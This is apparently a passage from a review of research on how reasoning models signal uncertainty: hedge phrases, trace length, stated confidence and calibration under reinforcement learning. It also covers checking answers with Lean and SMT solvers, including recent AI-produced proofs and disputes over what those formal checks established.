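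The researchers also divided each whole trace into stages, for example 50, and followed the phrases through them. Their main measure is the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases were denser than confident ones. If this was true in 8 of the first 10 stages, the measure is 0.8. A value above a set threshold predicts failure. The researchers used separate problems to choose the phrases, set the threshold and test the measure, and its predictions were right about 86% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 70% of the time, because the models solved about 70% of the problems on average.

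In a separate comparison, predicting from a random half of the phrases instead of the full list reduced average accuracy from 85% to 67%. A simple classifier that used the model's activations at the end of the question, before any reasoning, was correct about 98% of the time. This suggests that much of the information in the phrases is about how hard the problem is for the model, a possibility Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

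Activations later in the trace also differ between right and wrong answers. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured two activation patterns associated with uncertainty while Qwen3-8B worked on 500 competition problems and 198 science questions. Both patterns began at similar levels in right and wrong traces, but near the end they fell sharply in the right ones and stayed high in the wrong ones. This makes it more plausible that late hedges reflect something inside the model, but it does not show that the model's wording expresses this uncertainty.

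### Trace length as a rival signal

A long trace has more room for hedges, so a count of hedges may mostly measure length. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested length itself in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, treating a shorter trace as more confident. They used four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, ten sets of questions and three ways of asking for confidence. On average, the AUROC of length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence. When the two were put on the same scale and added, the sum beat either one alone in 110 of the 120 cases. Length was not a useful signal in the model that all four were built from, so it became one through training to reason.

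Devic and colleagues explain this with what they call forking tokens, words such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively". A model tends to write them at points where its next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning the text could easily have continued differently. They prefer this term to "expressions of doubt", which they think risks treating the model as a person. In the reasoning models they examined, the number of forking tokens had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with the length of the trace.

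For OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC was 0.728 for trace length and 0.738 for the count of the 50 highest-entropy tokens. The best single word on each set of questions, usually "maybe", reached 0.724, though choosing it after seeing the results inflates its score. Hedge counts and length are therefore largely interchangeable. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' share of hedged sentences and Pandey and colleagues' ratio both reduce the effect of length, but the rule of accepting traces with no hedges does not, because a short trace has fewer chances to include one. A fair test would compare this rule with accepting the shortest quarter of traces.

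Difficulty explains some of the effect of length, but apparently not all. Devic and colleagues took 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty and compared only problems with the same rating. Length still predicted correctness better than chance at every level. This control depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's ratings, which may not match how difficult the problems are for another model.

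The pattern could also be an artifact of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a version of GRPO without this division. The average AUROC of length still rose from 0.558 to 0.591, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 0.585. These gains are small, but they show that the division is not the only cause.

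The length of a model's reasoning stops predicting whether its answer is correct when questions are far too hard for the model. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that on Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with every additional 1,000 words of reasoning. They found no such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, where both models got about 9% right. Devic and colleagues also found that length and stated confidence became less useful on their hardest questions, though most of their ten main question sets cover medicine, general knowledge and science, and all their models came from the Qwen family. On competition mathematics, however, length also predicted correctness well when Mallappa compared it with token confidence.

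### Hedges in the final answer

Users often see only the final answer, and many products hide or summarize the trace. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions about trivia, geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and they answered the rest.

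Two raters classified each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). Wrong answers were hedged 24.7% of the time and right ones 11.1%. Separating wrong answers from right ones by whether they were hedged gives an AUROC of about 0.57 (0.5 plus half the difference between these shares). Using all three categories gave 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wrong answers were hedged only slightly more often when the question was missing information (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%).

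The 75.3% figure depends on how hedges are defined. "Likely" did not count as one here, although it is among SELFDOUBT's seed words. The raters agreed poorly on this category at first, but after rereading the definitions and scoring it again, they agreed perfectly on the answers both had rated. A broader definition would lower the share of unhedged errors, but it would also count more correct answers as hedged, so AUROC might not improve.

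Hedges in final answers also do not reflect how much a model's answers vary. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of answers to factual questions with agreement between repeated samples. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a scale where 1 means the wording matches the agreement and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

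Training helped much more. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured how often the others contradicted each one. Another model then rewrote each answer with a phrase that matched its level of agreement, ranging from "unlikely" for 20–30% to "certain" for more than 90%. After training on these rewritten answers, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.79. But because the training target is agreement between answers, a mistake that a model makes consistently would still sound certain.

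Doubt seems to show more when the visible text includes some reasoning. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, studied 30,300 labels that four models, including GPT-5 and o3, gave to teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons. Each label came with a short explanation, and explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to contain hedges such as "might" and "could". However, classifying a teacher's remark takes judgment, so it is not a formal task.

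The figures from Sadi and colleagues should not carry over directly to formal tasks. Their questions mainly tested recall, and half lacked information needed to answer them, whereas a competition problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. The researchers also asked for concise answers and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and the study provides no evidence about hedges in those traces.

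Hedges in the final answer are probably a weak signal of doubt on formal tasks too, and may be even weaker there. The answer is often just a number, a program or a proof script, which leaves little room for "perhaps". A model could write "maybe" many times in its trace and still give the user only "10".

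## The view that formal answers should be checked whatever the confidence

Token probabilities, agreement among answers, stated percentages and hedges are all ways to estimate whether an answer is right. On many formal tasks, a program can check the answer directly. If a proof assistant accepts a proof of the intended statement, the statement is true, however confident the model was. On this view, a program should check the answers that a model proposes.

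A checker can make even a very unreliable model useful. If a model finds a valid proof on only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 500 attempts have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one valid proof. A checker can find that proof by testing every attempt, whereas a confidence score would have to rank it above hundreds of invalid ones. A checker also rejects a mistake that the model makes every time, which agreement between samples cannot detect.

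Some verdicts are more informative than others. When a proof assistant rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. For example, a function meant to return the second-largest number in a list might handle [3, 8, 5] and [9, 2, 4] correctly and still fail on [7, 7, 3], where it isn't clear whether the answer should be 7 or 3.

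### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, and most of the recent machine-checked AI mathematics uses it. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even goes through these steps:

1. The author states the theorem in Lean: for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Lean's library defines "a is even" to mean that a = k + k for some number k.
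2. The author writes the proof. Since a = k + k and b = m + m, the proof offers k + m as the number that shows a + b to be even.
3. This leaves an equation to prove: (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m). The author can call a tactic, a program that looks for the missing steps and writes them out in full.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model wrote the step. If the proof had offered k × m instead, the equation would be false for most numbers and the kernel would reject it.
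5. Lean can then list the axioms the proof relies on. Three are standard. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the list will show that the proof has a gap.

### What a solver does

To use a solver for logical constraints, the model only has to translate the problem, not write a proof. The most common kind is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3. It takes a list of variables and constraints, usually written in a standard language called SMT-LIB, and searches for values that meet all the constraints at once. It returns "sat" with the values if it finds some, "unsat" if it proves that none exist, or "unknown" if it can't determine either.

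Take the islander A who says of himself and B, "We are both knaves". Let a be true if A is a knight, and b be true if B is. A's claim is true exactly when A is a knight, which gives the constraint

a = (not a and not b)

If a is true, the right-hand side is false, which is a contradiction. So a must be false, which means the right-hand side is also false and b is true. To prove that B is a knight, one adds the opposite, b = false, as a constraint. The first constraint then reduces to a = not a, and the solver returns "unsat". This counts as a proof because the result covers every possible combination of values.

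### Machine-checked mathematics by late 2026

Until recently, this view was hard to follow in practice because translating research mathematics into Lean took experts months or years. AI systems now do much of that work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Within a week, according to a Lean expert whose account was reposted by skybrian, the company Logical Intelligence said its system had translated the entire paper into Lean. The expert says he and a colleague looked at the result and confirmed it.

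In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. The model found the arguments using about $2,000 of tokens in total, then wrote a Lean proof of each result. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the published proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by the blogger Willison, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

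AI systems have also formalized famous older proofs. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) covers the theorem that characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, and cites Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem from September. In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, again with a Lean proof.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

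Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what its author meant. For example, the 100-metre fence discussed earlier needs 11 posts, one every 10 metres. A model might translate the problem as counting the multiples of 10 in Lean's "range 100", which looks right but contains only the numbers from 0 to 99. This leaves out the post at 100 metres, so Lean accepts a valid proof that there are 10 posts. With "range 101", Lean would reject 10 and accept 11.

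Contradictory conditions are even worse. If a translation requires a whole number p to be both greater than 5 and less than 5, no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement about p.

People therefore still read the statements. In the Poincaré project, four reviewers checked that the final theorem and the main intermediate results expressed the intended mathematics. In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers formalized part of their geometry proof in about 240,000 lines of Lean. They entered results from earlier literature as assumptions of the final theorem, so the Lean proof depends on those assumptions being worded correctly. They call checking the assumptions by hand "tedious but manageable" and note that Lean cannot verify that a formal proof corresponds to the one in the paper.

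Some papers list the differences between their results and the versions proved in Lean. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table showing the form in which Lean proves each result. The main theorem appears as stated, but one condition used in the proof requires a degree of at least 7 instead of the paper's 5. The change is harmless because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree, but readers can judge that only if they know about the change.

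Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the proposition written in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement described in the announcement, all of which can differ. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof Lean accepted for the December result on four-dimensional spheres covers a single counterexample, while the six accompanying manuscripts make broader claims, including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. A further consequence of another OpenAI construction, from October, is that the group it produces is non-sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement leaves this out. Neither omission is an error, but a reader who sees "verified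 in Lean" could easily think the check covered more than it did.

### Measuring translation errors

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often translation goes wrong and whether any signal reveals the errors. Five models answered questions from four datasets, with five responses sampled per question. The models either answered directly in text or wrote an SMT-LIB program for Z3 to solve. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge. The other three datasets test logic. ProntoQA and ProofWriter state facts and rules in simple, regular English, and FOLIO uses more natural language. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the direct answers, then the accuracy of the solver's answers.

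| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% → 79.8% | 100% → 99.8% | 88.9% → 94.2% | 94.5% → 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 82.9% → 67.2% | 100% → 45.0% | 80.6% → 58.0% | 93.3% → 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% → 77.6% | 99.4% → 74.4% | 94.2% → 49.4% | 92.5% → 52.0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 71.9% → 53.6% | 98.2% → 90.0% | 49.0% → 66.6% | 90.1% → 56.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 67.6% → 45.0% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 40.6% → 75.4% | 90.2% → 73.2% |

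Using the solver lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 cases and raised it in four. Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite gained 34.8 points on ProofWriter, and o3-mini lost 44.5 on FOLIO. Both are logic sets, although the paper's summary lists the 44.5-point loss under factual tasks. DeepSeek-v3 lost even more on ProntoQA, at 55 points. On StrategyQA, the only factual set, the largest loss was 22.6 points. Z3's inferences are correct, so Ganguly and colleagues attribute the losses to the translations. Three of the four gains came on ProofWriter, for models that did poorly when reasoning in text or, like o3-mini, translated well. The fourth was o3-mini's gain of 1.5 points on StrategyQA.

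These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the large Lean projects show how much translation has improved since. But the study is still useful for its second question, because Z3 returns an equally definite verdict whether or not the puzzle was translated correctly. If a model writes "or" instead of "and" in the knaves puzzle, the constraint becomes a = (not a or not b), and the solver proves that A is a knight and B a knave, when in fact A is the knave and B the knight.

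Token probabilities, which were available only for DeepSeek-v3, were little help in finding such errors. Their entropy separated right from wrong solver answers with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.70 on the four sets. Using the best entropy threshold to decide which answers to withhold reduced the error rate by about 2% on three sets and by 27% on the fourth. One likely reason is that an SMT-LIB program contains many brackets and keywords that are easy to predict, so the few choices that affect the meaning have little weight in the average.

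Ganguly and colleagues sampled many programs and broke each one down into the grammar rules that generate it, such as a rule that allows a condition to consist of two conditions joined by "and". At each kind of choice, a rule's probability is the share of times the samples use it, and the entropy of these probabilities, in bits, measures the uncertainty. For example, a model can express "all cats are mammals" with one "for all" rule or write a separate constraint for every named cat. The entropy is 1 bit if the samples split evenly between the two, and 0.29 bits if 95% of them use "for all". Grammar entropy is the average over all kinds of choice, weighted by how often each occurs.

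They tested 25 measures, some of which combined several others. The table shows how well the main ones predicted whether the solver's answer was right, measured by AUROC.

| Measure | StrategyQA, o3-mini | StrategyQA, DeepSeek-v3 | ProofWriter, o3-mini | ProofWriter, Flash 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Agreement between text answers | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
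| Agreement between solver answers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Trained combination of measures | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The grammar entropy AUROC of 0.93 that the paper highlights as near-perfect error detection in logic almost certainly rests on a single wrong answer. The AUROC values of the grammar measures in that column are all multiples of 1/186, which is what one wrong answer and 93 right ones would produce when ties count as half. Grammar entropy ranked the wrong answer as less certain than about 93% of the right ones. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, which made more errors on the same set, grammar entropy was barely better than guessing.

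The results also seem too favorable in general. None of the 100 AUROC values the paper reports for this task is below 0.5, although several of the measures have no obvious connection with correctness. Some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, especially with only one error to detect. The researchers would get this pattern if they chose the direction of each measure after seeing the results. The headline claim that withholding doubtful answers cuts errors by 14% to 100% needs similar caution, since removing one error can be a 100% reduction.

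The trained combination did well in all four cases, and grammar entropy beat agreement for DeepSeek-v3 on StrategyQA, so program structure probably holds some information. But counts of grammar rules alone can miss serious ambiguities. One of the paper's examples is "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." The sentence can mean that everyone has to work hard, or that only the physics students do. Both readings use one "and" and one "or", so the counts can't distinguish them.

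### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results in August became a test of how much a Lean proof settles. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Every countable group has a group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators that preserves some of the group's structure. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* describes Connes's conjecture that this algebra determines the group if the group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T), a technical form of rigidity. A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates ghg⁻¹, with g in the group. A disproof needs two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

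The conditions make the problem hard. There are two groups with four elements. In one, some element has to be applied four times to get back to the start, while in the other, two applications are always enough. The groups are different but have the same algebra, four copies of the complex numbers. Both also have property (T), as every finite group does. If a formal statement of the conjecture accidentally left out the ICC condition, Lean would accept this example as a disproof.

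OpenAI constructed an infinite family of groups with the same algebra. Nielsen then wrote a paper calling the disproof invalid. According to the part of the abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on September 13, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent failures. Nielsen reports Lean proofs of both objections, also with no errors and no "sorry", and concludes that "The conjecture remains open."

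So each side had a proof that Lean accepted. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, both formal theorems are true and can't contradict each other. At least one side must have been wrong about what its theorem meant, and running Lean again could not show which.

Other work settled the main question. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups as a counterexample and proves both conditions directly. He developed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI, and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's groups share one component and differ in the other, so that one group has elements that return to the start after four repetitions and the other group has none. Zhou's two groups have the same components but differ in how one component acts on the other. A paper on Anthropic's site, *Two non-isomorphic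 ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another pair, built from 4 × 4 matrices of whole numbers.

So the conjecture is false, and Nielsen was wrong to conclude that it remains open. The evidence also favors OpenAI's construction. Zhou describes its groups as ICC with property (T), and the audit by Sienicki and Sienicki includes one assessment of the construction, which found no substantive error. But Zhou's result is a single pair, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem about an infinite family. Zhou used Lean only for selected parts of his argument, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, lists a formalization of his counterexample as conditional.

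### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs have no formal version, so people or models have to grade them, which is less reliable than formal checking. First Proof is a test in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own research. Sienicki and Sienicki recall that OpenAI initially considered one of its attempts likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and others.

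The audit of the ten August results shows that human checking can be uneven. It examined 18 assessments, one to three per result, and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. Some reviewers recalculated constants or checked individual lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the argument. Two reviewers of the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture found no error but disagreed about how much revision it needed. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. OpenAI had also published a Lean proof, so unless its formal statement misstates the conjecture, the reservation is mainly about whether a mathematician can follow the written argument.

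The reviewers made mistakes too. In an early assessment of the proof on quantum parallel repetition, they reported an apparent error in a condition about the probability of failure. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol meant "failure". Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the original. A language model that grades proofs from extracted text could be misled in the same way.

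The audit also warns that its reviewers' expressions of confidence "are not calibrated numerical probabilities". A phrase such as "very likely correct" is hard to interpret whether it comes from a mathematician or a model, and for much the same reasons.

Formal checking lets expert readers start by trying to understand a proof instead of verifying it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes about a problem on which he had proved a weaker result in 2016. He presumed that OpenAI's proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, and expected to need time to digest the argument. This approach is sensible if someone has also compared the Lean statement with the theorem.

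### Where confidence is still needed

Checking takes time and compute, so someone has to decide what to check. A model may produce hundreds of candidate proofs, only a few of which are worth translating into Lean, and many everyday questions have no formal version. Ranking the candidates by confidence can bring a valid one to the top sooner. Only discrimination matters for this ranking, since the checker will reject any bad candidate that ranks too high. Calibration matters when deciding whether to check at all, because that requires weighing the effort of a check against the probability and harm of a mistake.

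Confidence is also needed for the translation. Let f be the probability that a formal statement is faithful to the original claim, and r the probability that the claim is true even if the statement is unfaithful. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the probability that the original claim is true is

f + (1 − f) × r

If f is 95% and r is 50%, this is 97.5%. The formula no longer includes the model's confidence in its proof, but it does include its confidence in the translation. The confidence in the translation has to be judged after the proof has passed, because passing is evidence about the translation.

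This matters most when a model can rewrite the statement as well as the proof. Suppose the original claim is false, and on 1% of attempts the model mistranslates it into something provable. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that Lean has accepted at least one is again about 99.3%. The repeated attempts that make a checker so useful for true claims will then almost guarantee what looks like a proof of a false one. The safest remedy is to have someone read the formal statement before the search for a proof begins, and to keep it unchanged during the search.

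Comparing translations from several models can help check that a formal statement matches the original claim. Each model translates the claim separately, and Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent. In the fence problem, a version with "range 100" gives 10 posts and one with "range 101" gives 11, so at least one is wrong. If every model writes "range 100", the versions will agree and the mistake will remain.

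## Whether longer reasoning and reinforcement learning improve calibration

Most of the models that now write proofs and programs produce long reasoning traces, partly because of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how this affects confidence. Some argue that reasoning helps a model recognize when it is uncertain. In the fence problem, for example, testing the method on a shorter fence can lead the model to correct its answer or lower its confidence. Others argue that a trace tends to justify whatever answer came first, because each sentence becomes input for the next. They also argue that rewarding only correct answers does not encourage a model to express doubt.

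Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning can affect calibration separately. A model can write a longer trace without further training, and reinforcement learning can change a model's confidence even when it answers without reasoning first. Studies that compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually vary both.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that training can worsen calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU with how often each option was right. They matched closely before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and much less well afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change. Kadavath and colleagues had already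 seen the same effect in Anthropic's models. Raising the temperature largely corrected it, which suggests that post-training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme.

This finding has limited bearing on today's reasoning models. In the test, GPT-4 answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Its post-training rewarded responses that people preferred, while reasoning models also learn from automatic checks of their answers. The test also didn't measure stated confidence.

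### Evidence that reasoning reveals doubt

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. It worked through each question, assessed its answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

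The paper's full tables support 32, because one reasoning model had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on a set of mathematical questions. The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. One model's figures are therefore probably a copying error, which puts six of the comparisons in doubt.

The trivia results are still convincing because accuracy hardly changed. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042, while its ordinary counterpart got 71.8% right with an ECE of 0.129. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. The mathematics results are more mixed. Each cell gives the ordinary model first, then the reasoning model.

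| Models | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | SuperGPQA | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | SuperGPQA | 60.9% → 66.9% | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | SuperGPQA | 34.3% → 57.1% | 0.336 → 0.205 | 0.590 → 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
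| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2% → 86.1% | 0.067 → 0.072 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% → 80.9% | 0.156 → 0.036 | 0.676 → 0.776 |

Accuracy rose in every row. If an overconfident model gets more answers right and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls, so some of the improvement on mathematics does not require the model to judge its uncertainty better. The GLM reasoning model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the ordinary model's did on both tests. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tends to give 95% confidence when its result is among the options and 85% when it has to pick the nearest one, so its lower confidence marks some of its errors.

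One study tracked confidence through reasoning traces by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length and making the model answer at once. The test used only factual questions, where early cuts barely affect accuracy. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning models' traces went on, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend.

The researchers also edited traces by R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model answer from the edited text. With the full trace, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. After another model removed the alternatives and corrections, leaving only the steps that led to the answer, ECE rose to 0.161, about the same as with no trace (0.150). AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734, so the removed text held some information about which answers were wrong. Removing only the hedging words worsened ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837.

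Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this effect. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by training a Qwen model to imitate reasoning traces from its larger R1 model, with no reinforcement learning at that stage. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, three such traces, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the length of reasoning within a single model, again R1-Distill-Qwen. They used 270 questions from five sets, including GSM8K and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). If the model stopped before using its allotted tokens, they added "Wait," to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Ranking clearly improved because average confidence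 in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right ones stayed near 95%, but 80% is still far too high for wrong answers.

The AUROC of stated confidence roughly matched that of semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers, after 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions but only after 3,500 on mathematics. At about 220 tokens on mathematics, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.86 for semantic entropy. The longer trace still gave more correct answers, 56% compared with 25%.

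Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own confidence and has to explore possible answers in text first. They gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which detected wrong answers about as well as the first model's own confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851. This makes it plausible that the stated confidence mostly summarizes the trace, but it doesn't rule out that the model holds information about its likely success before it starts reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, could predict success from activations at that stage, so the model may hold that information without being able to state it.

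### Evidence that reasoning reinforces mistakes

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models are usually overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini model on five sets of questions. Most of the sets test knowledge, though one includes abstract algebra. They varied the depth of reasoning only for Claude and o3-mini.

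Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average over the five sets. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose by more. When a model can't recall a fact, further reasoning can add text supporting a guess without supplying the fact.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every depth. From low to high depth, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. If a model became a little more confident about everything, its ECE would rise here and might fall on questions it always gets right. The result therefore shows that confidence in persistent errors grew, but not that it grew faster than confidence in right answers.

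Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly raised average ECE, while asking the model to look for flaws lowered it. The gain was largest on SimpleQA, but Claude's calibration got worse. Much of this gain could come from lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would help most on a set where accuracy was below 40%. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the second reading also separated right answers from wrong ones.

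Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that the harm arises because an early guess shapes the text that follows, which makes the trace look more and more consistent and raises the model's stated confidence without making the guess more likely to be right. They tested two Llama models on 47 trap questions, mostly logic and arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and ran each question three times. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses could be scored. They varied the amount of reasoning only for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, average confidence is the sum of the paper's figures for accuracy and overconfidence.

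| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | ECE as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim on ECE, which was highest with brief reasoning. But these ECE values can't be right, because ECE as the paper defines it is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and every value in the last column is smaller than that difference. The overconfidence figures are more useful, and they are evidence against the claim, since the model was most overconfident with no reasoning.

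Confidence stayed above 95% throughout, so almost all the change came from accuracy. The rise in accuracy from 46% to 74% also conflicts with the assumption that reasoning can't change whether the first guess is right. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the sample is small and that unsure models may have given more of the unusable responses, which would exaggerate overconfidence. The study is good evidence that a small model can be almost certain of wrong answers to puzzles, but very weak evidence that longer reasoning causes this.

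### Why accuracy rewards might work against calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the same parameters in different directions. Suppose a model solving the fence problem writes careful traces that reach the correct answer, 11, with confidence 0.9, and hasty traces that reach 10 with confidence 0.7. If it writes each kind half the time, its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.8, so it is overconfident. Training for accuracy makes careful traces more likely, which also raises average confidence. If the model is instead trained to reduce average confidence, hasty traces become more likely and accuracy falls.

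Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, φ the confidence that goes with a trace, c the average confidence and ℓ the calibration loss. The paper shows that

(accuracy gradient) · (calibration gradient) = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves a goal fastest. A negative product means the two goals conflict. In the example, with squared error as the loss, ∂ℓ/∂c is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 and the covariance is 0.05, so the product is −0.03. The product is negative whenever the model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

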